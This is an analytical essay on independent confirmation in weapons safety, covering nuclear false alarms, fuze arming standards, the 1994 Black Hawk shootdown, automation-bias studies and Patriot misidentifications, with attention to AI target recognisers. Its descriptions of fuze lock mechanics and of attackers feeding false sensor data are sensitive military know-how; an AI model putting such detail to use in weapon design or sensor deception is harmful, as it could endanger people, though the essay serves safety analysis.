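Accounts differ on how dangerous the alarm was. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war, arguing that starting engines is reversible and that many steps remained before an attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views fit the evidence, because a launch was still far off but a single bad message had moved forces twice in four days. GAO put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the cost of repairs and better testing after the false alarms at more than $16 million. The senators also asked whether controllers busy tracing stray data could have handled a real attack that followed, which nobody has tested in a real emergency.

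### A satellite alarm before radar could answer, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and then, by the usual account, four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) says he is credited with saving the world by deliberately not acting on the warning. Much of the detail comes from what Petrov recalled years later, so it deserves some caution.

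The indications at Petrov's post all came from the satellite system, so the five reported launches did not independently corroborate one another, and the same system's high confidence rating could not confirm them. Soviet ground radars never detected any missiles, but they could not have done so until the missiles rose above their horizon, well into the flight. Petrov made his judgement within minutes, before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He recalled thinking that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was still new.

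The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled the heat of rocket motors. If so, this is the only one of the three alarms in which the sensor itself gave a false reading, which is the problem dual phenomenology is meant to solve. The second sensor would have shown no attack, but too late for Petrov's report. He relied instead on his expectation about how a war would start. That expectation came from outside the satellite system, but it would have misled him if the United States had fired only five missiles.

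### Two people, one order

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act before a critical step in handling or launching a nuclear weapon. It guards against a single person taking such a step, which is a different danger from the one addressed by independent confirmation, although people sometimes describe the rule that way. Hays describes missile crews who validate a launch message and use a two-key system, as well as arrangements that prevent any one person from knowing enough to complete the procedure alone.

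Either officer can refuse, which stops a single person from launching by mistake or on a whim. But both officers work from the same order. They can use the message to check that the order is genuine, but not whether missiles are really coming. An order the president gave because of a false warning would still be genuine. Dual phenomenology provides separate inputs, whereas the two-person rule only provides separate authority over the launch. A system could have both and still allow a false warning to end in a launch, because the officers who can refuse don't see the radar data.

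Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the decision about whether an attack is under way separate from the response to it. One command would assess the evidence, and another would control the weapons. They found nobody who disagreed but admitted that the question had received little formal study. The separation works as a check only if the responding command can't act without the assessing command's agreement.

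### Merging the sensors before anyone compares them

Modern warning systems increasingly combine data from several sensors before a person assesses it. This can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, let the system keep working when a sensor fails, and help it recognise a missile sooner. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warnings clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more decision-makers.

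Combining data from two sensors into a single probability can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose the odds that a missile is present are 99 to 1 based on the infrared data alone and 3 to 7 based on the radar data alone. Software that starts from even odds and treats the two as independent evidence multiplies them and gets 297 to 7, or about 98%. If the alarm threshold is 95%, the operator gets a warning and may never learn that the radar data suggested there was probably no missile.

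Multiplying the odds is correct if both sets are accurate and the sensors err independently, and fusion then uses the evidence better than a crude vote would. But if sunlight produced the 99 to 1 odds, the radar's conflicting reading is the most valuable information available, and the combined figure hides it, while separate assessments would show the disagreement.

In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) find this kind of merging in Chinese technical writing. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could practise dual phenomenology. The US Defense Department believes China uses these sensors to allow a counterstrike before an enemy's warheads explode. But Richter and Tom cite several studies by authors linked to the Chinese military that feed measurements from many sensors into one automated judgement, and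 they find Chinese analysts who hope AI will help tell real alarms from false ones. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical works on AI, which found that the writers of those works worried mainly about missing real events, an emphasis US military analysts did not share.

Richter and Tom conclude from this that China likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards, though they say secrecy makes it hard to be confident. Their evidence supports an interest in fusion more strongly than the absence of a second check, because researchers publish papers about algorithms while rules for nuclear use usually stay secret. Some Chinese experts also worry openly about false alarms. In 2021, one cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* to argue against automated retaliation.

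The United States has similar ambitions. Hays describes a ground system for new warning satellites that would improve data fusion, and plans for AI that would assign tracking among radars and satellites and reduce false alarms. He also insists that fusion software must preserve corroborated indications from independent sensors. He quotes Congress's policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. The head of Strategic Command promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. Neither statement, as Hays quotes it, requires that the human see the satellite and radar assessments separately.

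Richter and Tom mention that fusion could be combined with dual phenomenology by making the fused result advisory or by using separate algorithms to assess the data from each kind of sensor. Using two algorithms would help less if both learned from the same simulations. Falcone and colleagues point out that real attacks are too rare to supply enough training data, so developers must simulate them from intelligence about foreign missiles. If that intelligence is wrong, the radar model and the infrared model could both misjudge a new missile.

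Operators may also lose the means to notice an error. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report a warning and whose modernised equipment no longer shows him the raw data. He would be worse off than the officers of June 1980, who could compare a faulty display with a working one. Because attacks almost never happen, he will also have watched the software correctly report "no attack" for years, which is little evidence of how reliable it is when it reports an attack.

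### Deliberate false data

An intruder might try to cause an error like the one in 1979 on purpose. Falcone and colleagues distinguish between hiding real missiles and inventing false ones, and they note that an attacker could corrupt parts before the military installs them. If an intruder fakes an attack in a single satellite feed, the radar will still show no missiles, but an intruder who reaches the computer that combines the feeds can fake both. The best defence against that is a direct line from each sensor that bypasses the shared computer, and someone whose job is to monitor those lines.

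In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley suggest that an enemy might also deceive the operators, either by causing repeated false alarms until officers stop trusting real ones or by persuading them that a nuclear explosion was a meteorite. They also object to a unanimity rule for the sensors that detect nuclear explosions, because it makes a missed report more likely. If two sensors each detect 95% of explosions and miss them independently, a rule requiring both to agree would report only about 90%.

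### When the second sensor is late or missing

Hays gives warning times of 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for some submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles. Falcone and colleagues estimate that a prompt launch from US silos takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, reaching the president and a decision. Any time a radar needs to confirm a satellite warning is part of those 25 minutes.

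Sometimes there is no suitable second sensor. The United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays warns that an attacker could exploit the gap with missiles from that direction. In 2021 China tested a vehicle that travels partly around the Earth, which makes an approach from the south more plausible. Cruise missiles and bombers pose the opposite problem. Richter and Tom explain that satellites have trouble detecting them because they give off far less heat than ballistic missiles.

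Falcone and colleagues favour "decide under attack", an idea from retired Admiral James Winnefeld that would make waiting for confirmation less risky. The president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Further sensor data, or the absence of any explosion, could serve as the confirmation. The proposal depends on forces surviving the attack and on a cancellation reaching them. If communications failed after a false alarm, the delayed strike could go ahead, although Falcone and colleagues expect that some lines would still work because no missiles had hit them.

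For shorter-range missiles, US commanders have chosen to accept more false reports so that troops hear of a threat sooner. The 2011 instruction calls this "assured" warning. It makes sense when the main response is to take shelter, since sheltering needlessly does little harm. But the same warnings also support missile defence and attacks on launchers, and a warning reliable enough for taking shelter may not be reliable enough for opening fire.

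## Two independent signals before a fuze arms

Weapons engineers already work under a written requirement that resembles independent confirmation. It applies to fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's main explosive charge. A fuze has to prevent an explosion during storage, transport, loading and launch, and then cause one at the target. Once a fuze is armed, its safety devices no longer prevent an explosion, so a fuze that arms in a depot or a gun barrel can kill the people handling the weapon.

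*Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army engineering briefing (Redington, 2024), traces the two-signal requirement to the Second World War. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Fuzes of the Second World War had to sense two independent physical conditions before they armed. Redington notes that most fuze safety requirements exist because soldiers and civilians were killed.

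### The wording of the rule

The US rule is in the military standard MIL-STD-1316. Its current edition, Revision F, is the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017). At least two of a fuze's safety features must be "independent and designed to minimize the potential for common cause failures". Each must be able to prevent arming by itself, and the stimuli that release them must come from different environments. The previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E* (1998), defines an environment as a specific physical condition to which the fuze may be exposed.

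NATO has the same rule in STANAG 4187 and its companion, *AOP-4187*, although member states can record reservations. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists Revision F and the June 2022 version of STANAG 4187 as the editions in force in August 2026, and reports that work on Revision G has started.

The rule provides both parts of independent confirmation. The two safety features have separate inputs because they respond to different environments, and separate authority because each can prevent arming on its own. The fuze therefore follows a unanimity rule, arming only if both features unlock.

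The US Army's fuze safety board interprets "different environments" strictly. Chris Janow, then its chair, explained in the 2011 briefing *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* that the failure or subversion of one safety feature must not affect the other, and that velocity and acceleration do not count as different environments. The board would reject two physically separate locks if launch acceleration released both. It makes an exception for multi-stage rockets, where the fuze can require two distinct boosts separated by a set time.

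The board also prefers environments to "events", which are signals from the munition itself, such as a report that its fins have opened or that its guidance is working well. A faulty munition might produce such a signal without having moved. If a second environment is very hard to sense, designers can use an event, but they should add a condition, such as a time window in which the event must occur.

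### A shell in the barrel

In a typical artillery fuze, a small, sensitive detonator sits in a rotor that holds it out of line with the rest of the explosive. If the detonator goes off in that position, the explosion should not reach the main charge. Two kinds of lock keep the rotor from turning.

If a 155 mm shell leaves a six-metre barrel at 800 metres a second, its acceleration averages about 5,400 times gravity for 15 milliseconds. This pushes a spring-loaded pin backwards relative to the shell, an effect called setback, and releases one of the fuze's two locks. If the barrel's spiral grooves turn the shell once every 3.1 metres, it leaves the muzzle spinning about 260 times a second. Holding a small weight in place one centimetre from the shell's axis then takes about 2,700 times the force of gravity on it. The weight's spring can't supply that much force, so the weight moves outward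 and releases the other lock. Once both locks are released, a rotor turns slowly, which delays arming until the shell is well clear of the gun.

If the same shell falls 1.5 metres, the height of a standard drop test, and stops within a millimetre, it decelerates at about 1,500 times gravity for less than half a millisecond. A harder surface could produce a higher peak, so designers make the setback lock respond only to a sustained push. Even if that lock opened, the fall would not spin the shell nearly fast enough to open the other. Rolling the shell along the ground at five metres a second would spin it, but the force on the small weight would be only about four times gravity. A stray electric current would open neither lock, and if it fired the detonator, the detonator would still be out of line.

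Firing the gun produces both stimuli, so they are strongly correlated in a real launch, as they should be. The locks protect people because almost no accident produces both. Similarly, an air-defence battery's radar and camera should agree when they detect a real attack drone, but the protection they provide depends on how often both mistake an ambulance for one.

An accident could defeat both locks without imitating a launch, for example if a fire weakened them or a heavy blow broke them. The Army therefore subjects fuzes to repeated jolts, tumbling, salt fog, sudden temperature changes and transport vibration. It runs some of these tests in sequence because a fuze may experience several of these conditions in its lifetime.

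### When the locks are electronic

Some electronic fuzes have no moving barrier between the explosives. They use an initiator that is hard to set off, and their safety features keep electrical energy away from it. Since 1984 the US standard has required that the initiator not go off from any electrical signal below 500 volts. Janow believed that 500 was simply the lowest figure everyone present could agree to, but he saw no compelling reason to change it.

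The NATO rules that Janow described require three switches in the path of the energy. Two are static, which means they close and stay closed, and no single environment or event can enable both. The third is dynamic. The fuze can build up its firing voltage only while this switch keeps opening and closing rapidly, so the voltage does not build up if the switch sticks in either position. Designers may not include a system clock in the arming device if its frequency could accidentally drive this switch. The circuit that controls the switches must have at least two physically separate parts, none of which can arm the fuze alone.

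Digital chips often decide when these switches close. If two chips of the same type control two safety features, one design fault could release both. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012) covers logic devices from microcontrollers to custom chips, and warns that engineers can use any of them unsafely. If logic devices control all the safety features, the joint fuze engineers' guidance requires at least two features to use dissimilar devices, meaning devices made by different methods or from different materials. A microcontroller and a custom chip would qualify. Where practical, one feature should use discrete components, such as individual transistors. Designers should choose the simplest device that can do the job, because a complex one has more modes of operation that nobody intended or noticed.

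Chips of different types can still share a mistaken specification, as the reactor-protection programs that Bishop reviewed did. For example, the fuze's designers might have misunderstood what its sensors would register during a launch.

The Army board also lets sensor readings pass through the guidance computer on their way to the fuze, but only if the computer leaves them unchanged. If the computer processes them, it becomes part of the safety system and needs the same costly certification. The board prefers separate sensors for guidance and safety. In the NORAD false alarm of 1979, by contrast, command posts received results that had all passed through one contaminated computer.

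### The failure limits

The US standard limits how often a fuze may fail at each stage. Redington gives these figures for launched munitions:

| Stage | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the distance at which an explosion would no longer seriously endanger the launch crew. The Army board defines it as the distance at which the crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has a 50 percent chance of breaking exposed skin.

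*MIL-STD-1316E* requires manufacturers to verify the failure rate by test and analysis as far as practical. Tests alone could hardly establish the strictest limit, 1 in a million. That would take about 4.6 million trials without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 4,600 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Engineers therefore rely on fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of individual faults into the probability of an accident.

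If an accident requires two faults, the fault tree multiplies their probabilities. Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million, which just meets the limit. This multiplication, which Redington calls exact and illustrates with two coin tosses, is exact only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each lock's failures also affected the other, both would fail about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the limit. A fault tree can show where two locks depend on the same part, but only if the engineers who draw it know about the connection. Redington concludes that safety depends on the quality of the assumptions in the analysis.

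Under the Army board's guidance, engineers treat software more cautiously, assigning software and microprocessor logic a failure probability close to 100%. They do this to avoid analysing an overly complex program, not because they expect it to fail that often. The other parts of the fuze must then be reliable enough to meet the limit without the software.

For the air-defence battery, this would mean assuming that the recogniser misidentifies every ambulance as a drone, then asking what would still stop the launcher from firing. A camera with its own recogniser would not count as a safeguard, because it also depends on software. This test is probably too strict for target identification, where almost any automatic check needs software to interpret its data, but it would show how much of the battery's claimed safety depends on recognisers whose errors nobody has measured together.

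### Who reviews the fuze

The Army Fuze Safety Review Board has existed since the late 1960s. Its members and advisers include specialists in software safety, electronics, explosives and human factors. The Navy and Air Force have their own boards, and the services jointly review fuzes for munitions they share. According to Redington, all the boards need detailed knowledge of how a fuze works, so a manufacturer can't keep its safety logic secret.

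A fuze needs an interim certificate from the Army board before initial production and a final one before fielding. Each certificate covers one fuze configuration in one application. Janow complained that some contractors and defence officials had implied to potential customers that a certified fuze would automatically pass in a different weapon. Changes that affect the safety system also require a review. If autonomous weapons followed the same practice, retraining either recogniser would require a review of the pair's certificate.

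However, the board can't always stop a programme. Under its own flow chart, the official in charge of the acquisition can decide whether to proceed without a certificate.

The board has also accepted designs that depart from its principles. Some medium-calibre rounds explode in the air at a point chosen by the gunner, often after passing over friendly troops. In one such design, launch acceleration released a setback lock, and a small piston later broke a tab that was still blocking the explosive path. The tab was not a true lock, and the piston used stored energy, which the standards discourage. The board accepted the design partly because the tab survived jolting and tumbling with the setback lock removed. Testing one safety feature with the other removed shows what it contributes alone, and an assessor could test a weapon's second check the same way.

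Cheap armed drones are now putting pressure on these reviews. A July 2025 memo from the US defence secretary gave weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. A drone that takes off gently also lacks the violent acceleration and spin that make an artillery launch easy to recognise. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new US guidelines for remotely controlled fuzes and a related NATO standard that was due for ratification in September 2026. The US guidelines cover armed drones that need to be recoverable.

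### Nuclear strong links

*MIL-STD-1316E* excludes nuclear weapons, for which the United States uses a stricter version of the same idea. In modern designs, two devices called strong links keep electrical energy away from the detonators. Each lets energy through only when it receives its own unique signal, typically a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds. One signal conveys a person's intent to use the weapon, and the other follows only after sensors detect the expected flight.

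A random sequence of 24 such pulses would match about once in 17 million attempts. Accidental electrical signals are not truly random, so engineers also choose patterns that repetitive noise is unlikely to produce. Other components, called weak links, fail permanently in a fire before the strong links do, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. US design criteria from 1968 require the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be less than one in a million. As with the two-person rule, a valid intent signal doesn't guarantee that the decision behind it was based on a true warning.

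### From launch to target

A shell aimed at the air ambulance accelerates and spins the same way as one aimed at a drone. Its fuze would arm, and every safety feature would have worked as the standard requires. The failure limits also apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection, so they don't cover people at the target.

Launch is also much easier to recognise than a lawful target. Engineers know a gun's acceleration and spin, can reproduce them in tests, and rarely need to worry about someone imitating them. But an enemy has good reason to make a decoy look like a target or a target look harmless. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel working for the Joint Staff, warned that autonomous systems are open to deception because they lack the common sense to judge faulty data, and that operators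 find it increasingly hard to predict how such systems will perform against an adversary who adapts. Hall still thought that existing US weapons reviews would need only minor changes. That seems optimistic for target identification, because an enemy can adopt new deceptions after the weapon has passed its tests.

A target's status can also change after a sensor has identified it, whereas evidence of launch remains valid because a shell can't return to the barrel. A soldier may surrender, or an ambulance may arrive beside a military vehicle. Confirmation of a target would therefore need a time limit, much as fuze reviewers accept some events only within a time window.

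The acceptable balance of errors also differs. A dud wastes a shot and may leave a dangerous unexploded shell, but it usually does less harm than a premature explosion. If a battery wrongly holds fire against an attack drone, people on the airfield may die.

The strict test for different environments may still be useful. Velocity and acceleration fail it because the same motion produces both. Radar and infrared sensors detect different physical effects, as in dual phenomenology, but both measure the object's appearance, and one decoy can fool both. If the battery had received an up-to-date flight plan for the ambulance, that would be a different kind of evidence, because it concerns who is flying and why.

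## People as the second check in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a US radar aircraft monitoring the area knew who was flying the helicopters and where they were going, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

The helicopters were part of Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Iraq's Kurds. The coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone in northern Iraq. An Air Force board investigated the shootdown for six weeks. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the investigation for Congress and corrected several of the board's findings.

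### Six chances to stop

Before the pilots fired, six checks could have exposed the mistake.

| Check | Its evidence | Its power to stop the attack | What it shared with other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily air tasking order | Flights known to the planners | None, but it could have warned the pilots | Both pilots relied on it |
| Radio identification query | Replies from the helicopters' equipment | None, but a friendly reply was a reason to hold fire | The same pilots interpreted the replies |
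| Radar aircraft's controllers | Radar, identification replies, the helicopters' radio reports | Could warn the pilots | The planners' habit of treating helicopters as separate |
| Command officer on the radar aircraft | Radio traffic and the crew's information | Could order the pilots to stop | Relied on the controllers and pilots |
| Lead pilot's visual pass | His own eyes | Could hold fire | The tasking order and the failed queries |
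| Wingman's visual pass | His own eyes, from further away | Could say he had not identified the helicopters | All of the above, plus the lead pilot's identification |

The air tasking order listed each day's flights. Because the Black Hawks' schedules were uncertain, the planners wrote "as required" instead of giving flight times. Under the rules, no other aircraft were to enter the zone until fighters had searched it with radar. The F-15 pilots were making that search, so they had good reason to think no friendly aircraft were ahead of them.

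The lead pilot's radar detected a slow, low-flying aircraft 40 miles away, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*. The pilots then used identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because equipment can fail or use the wrong code.

The pilots said they got no lasting reply to their queries. The board's president partly blamed the helicopters' use of a general code meant for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had corrected them. But an Air Force task force found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, some of his queries should have displayed a reply whatever code the helicopters used.

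On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that he had at first received a friendly reply to a second, encrypted query. Nine days later, he testified that the reply had lasted only a second and that he had taken it for a system anomaly. Neither the board nor GAO could establish why the encrypted query then failed. Under a unanimity rule, even a one-second friendly reply would have been a reason to hold fire until someone could explain it.

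### The radar aircraft

The crew of the radar aircraft, an AWACS (airborne warning and control system), had the best evidence of the helicopters' identity. However, one controller on board handled flights to and from the no-fly zone, while another handled flights inside it. The helicopters were still using the first controller's radio frequency, so their crews could not hear the fighter pilots talking to the second.

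According to a chronology in The Virginian-Pilot, the helicopters entered mountainous terrain and disappeared from the AWACS radar nine minutes before the F-15s entered Iraq. Their IFF replies reappeared about seven minutes before the shootdown, at first intermittently and then continuously for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the AWACS crew to tell them apart.

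The fighter pilots twice reported unknown aircraft to the AWACS crew, and nobody replied that friendly helicopters were in the area. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that this was the crew's first mission in the theatre. The crew's commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. In the board president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, the controllers also shared the view that the helicopters were not an integral part of the air operation.

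The command officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots were supposed to tell him about any intercept of an unidentified aircraft. They did not contact him directly, but he knew about the intercept from their conversation with the controller. He testified that he was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap, and that he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly.

His authority to order a stop was not independent confirmation, because the pilots could attack without his agreement. His silence therefore had the same effect as approval. If they had needed his consent, his uncertainty would have delayed the attack.

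### Two passes and a two-word reply

The rules required a visual identification. The lead pilot stayed high for as long as possible because he was worried about ground fire and hitting the terrain, then dropped down and looked for three or four seconds. He identified the helicopters as Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. He saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He told GAO that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

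The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds. The wingman, who had looked at them for two or three seconds from further away, answered "Tally two". The board concluded that the lead pilot reasonably took this as confirmation. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. An officer who investigated the charges against him thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which would have relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters independently. Each pilot then fired one missile. The board found it unlikely that either had been close enough to see the helicopters' markings.

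The belief that no friendly helicopters were present affected how the pilots interpreted everything that followed. It made silence on IFF seem like a sign of an enemy and a brief friendly reply seem like a fault. A glimpse of the helicopter can do little to change such a belief. For example, if a pilot thinks the odds are 100 to 1 that any helicopter in the area is hostile, and his glimpses are right nine times out of ten, seeing what looks like a Black Hawk lowers those odds only to about 11 to 1. A pilot who started with even odds would, after the same glimpse, think the helicopter nine times more likely to be friendly than hostile.

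Both pilots started from the same information, as do the officers who carry out a nuclear launch under the two-person rule. The lead pilot then shared his conclusion too, by including it in his question to the wingman. If he had asked "What do you see?", the wingman would have had to name a type of helicopter or admit that he couldn't.

### Whose failure was it?

An Air Force task force emphasised individual mistakes, saying that the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture and that the pilots had misidentified the helicopters. Officials from the operation also told GAO about poor discipline among F-15 pilots. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored a command officer's repeated orders to break off an intercept. The overall commander thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots had contributed to the F-15 pilots' haste in the shootdown, since two F-16s were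 due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after them.

The board's explanation was closer to organisational drift, in which routines gradually depart from the written rules. Its president described a chain of events that began when headquarters failed to give its units clear guidance. Helicopter crews had got used to using the wrong code, and AWACS crews to not following the helicopters. The board's legal adviser said contacting the command officer "may not have been common practice". Drift is a weaker excuse for not contacting the officer, because after the earlier intercept the director of operations had told the F-15 detachment's representative that the command officer's word was final.

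Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the launch-interceptor experiment, favoured an explanation based on system design. Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the shootdown to inadequate control over safety at every level of the organisation. The first changes made afterwards support this view, because most of them gave someone evidence that they had lacked in April. Commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the tasking order, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and required spoken confirmation that each aircraft's encrypted IFF was working before the aircraft could enter the zone. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

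One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Many had common origins in the design and routines of the operation; if the mistakes had been independent, the shootdown would have been an almost impossible coincidence. These common origins also explain why careful people at several points could have missed the same helicopters, but not why the pilots fired after one pass each. The ground-based mission director said the fighters had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone. The wingman said, with hindsight, that the pilots should have made another pass.

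### How often people defer to a machine

In 1994, people were mostly checking other people. A person confirming an autonomous weapon's target would be checking a machine, which adds the risk that they will rely on its advice more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it despite good reason to trust it (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied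 whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages overconfidence in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

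In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the predicted rate of switching to the AI's wrong advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

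The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Military training may not have caused the difference, because the surveys were three years apart and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, then someone who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% would then be very weak evidence of distrust. The figures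 for wrong advice would probably understate deference, because participants who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% otherwise), while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer will usually do well to trust a well-tested recogniser, but she cannot tell from its test record when a particular identification is wrong.

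Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better recogniser could therefore make the person checking it less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A person who judges the target before seeing the machine's answer can't defer to it. Suppose the recogniser has labelled the air ambulance a drone, and an operator with a separate camera feed would make the same mistake 10% of the time. If only her first answer counts, that is how often she will falsely confirm the target. If she can revise her answer after seeing the label, and abandons a correct answer 18% of the time, roughly the rate for the public in the experiment, she will falsely confirm the target in about 26% of cases. At the cadets' rate,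 the figure would be about 17%.

This calculation covers only the effect of letting people revise their answers, because all participants in both experiments answered before they saw the advice. Showing the advice first could have a larger effect, because people who have already answered may be reluctant to change their answer, while people who start with the machine's label may look only for features that fit it.

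Ignoring the machine's answer also has a drawback, because people sometimes correct their mistakes after seeing it. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in practice and then changed their answers after seeing the algorithm's advice. About half of these changes were corrections among those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew the most. A weapon's rules could keep some of this benefit by allowing the operator to change from "fire" to "hold" after she sees the label, but not from "hold" to "fire" without new evidence. This would prevent false confirmations caused by deference, but it would also lead to more missed engagements.

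An operator who judges a target without seeing the machine's identification can still share the beliefs of the machine's designers. If the lead pilot had kept his identification to himself, the wingman would still have expected to find no friendly helicopters. The operator therefore also needs information from outside the weapon, such as the route the Black Hawk crews had reported by radio.

### What a person adds, and what gets in the way

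People can use context that a recogniser was not built to process. In the intercept a week before the shootdown, the command officer ordered the F-15s to break off because he had determined that the Iraqi aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and suspected a trap. A correct label from a recogniser would have given him no reason to stop.

A person can also explain a decision and be held responsible for it. The board took testimony from 137 witnesses, and without it nobody would have learned that the two pilots understood "Tally two" differently. Of the 14 officers investigated, only one faced a court-martial, which acquitted him, and most of the others received letters of reprimand or milder rebukes. The Air Force chief of staff later barred both pilots from flying duties for three years. The prospect of such consequences may make people more careful, but neither pilot made a second pass.

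The most relevant argument for a human confirmer is that people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. The aircraft experiments do not test this, because the researchers chose at random when the AI would be wrong. A real recogniser is more likely to fail on a blurred or unusual image, which a person may also find hard to identify. The experiments measure how often people give in to bad advice, but not how often a person and a real recogniser, judging separately, would misidentify the same aircraft.

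People can also override a machine when it is right. The US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly overrode it. A rule that let either the crew or the system block an attack would have prevented this one.

Workload and organisational habits can weaken the check further. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two fatal accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Faster targeting adds to the pressure. Maven, a US system, gives commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days. An operator who must approve hundreds of targets may have no more time for each than the F-15 pilots had for their passes.

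How much a person can contribute therefore depends heavily on the time available. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 160 seconds to cover the eight kilometres from where it is detected to the airfield. That could be enough time for an operator to examine a separate camera image and call an air-traffic controller. A missile travelling at 800 metres a second covers the same distance in 10 seconds, the longest that participants in the aircraft experiments had to judge a single picture.

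## Air-defence identification failures in Iraq in 2003 and Kuwait in 2026

In automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system is an autonomous weapon system, because it selects and engages targets unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Most of the checks that could have exposed the mistake about the Tornado were broken or missing. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, operators at three posts agreed on an incorrect identification.

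### How a battery decides

A Patriot battery's radar detects and follows an object, and the battery's computer classifies the resulting track. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and the lack of a reply to an IFF query among the factors the computer uses. A symbol on the operators' screens then shows the classification, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals.

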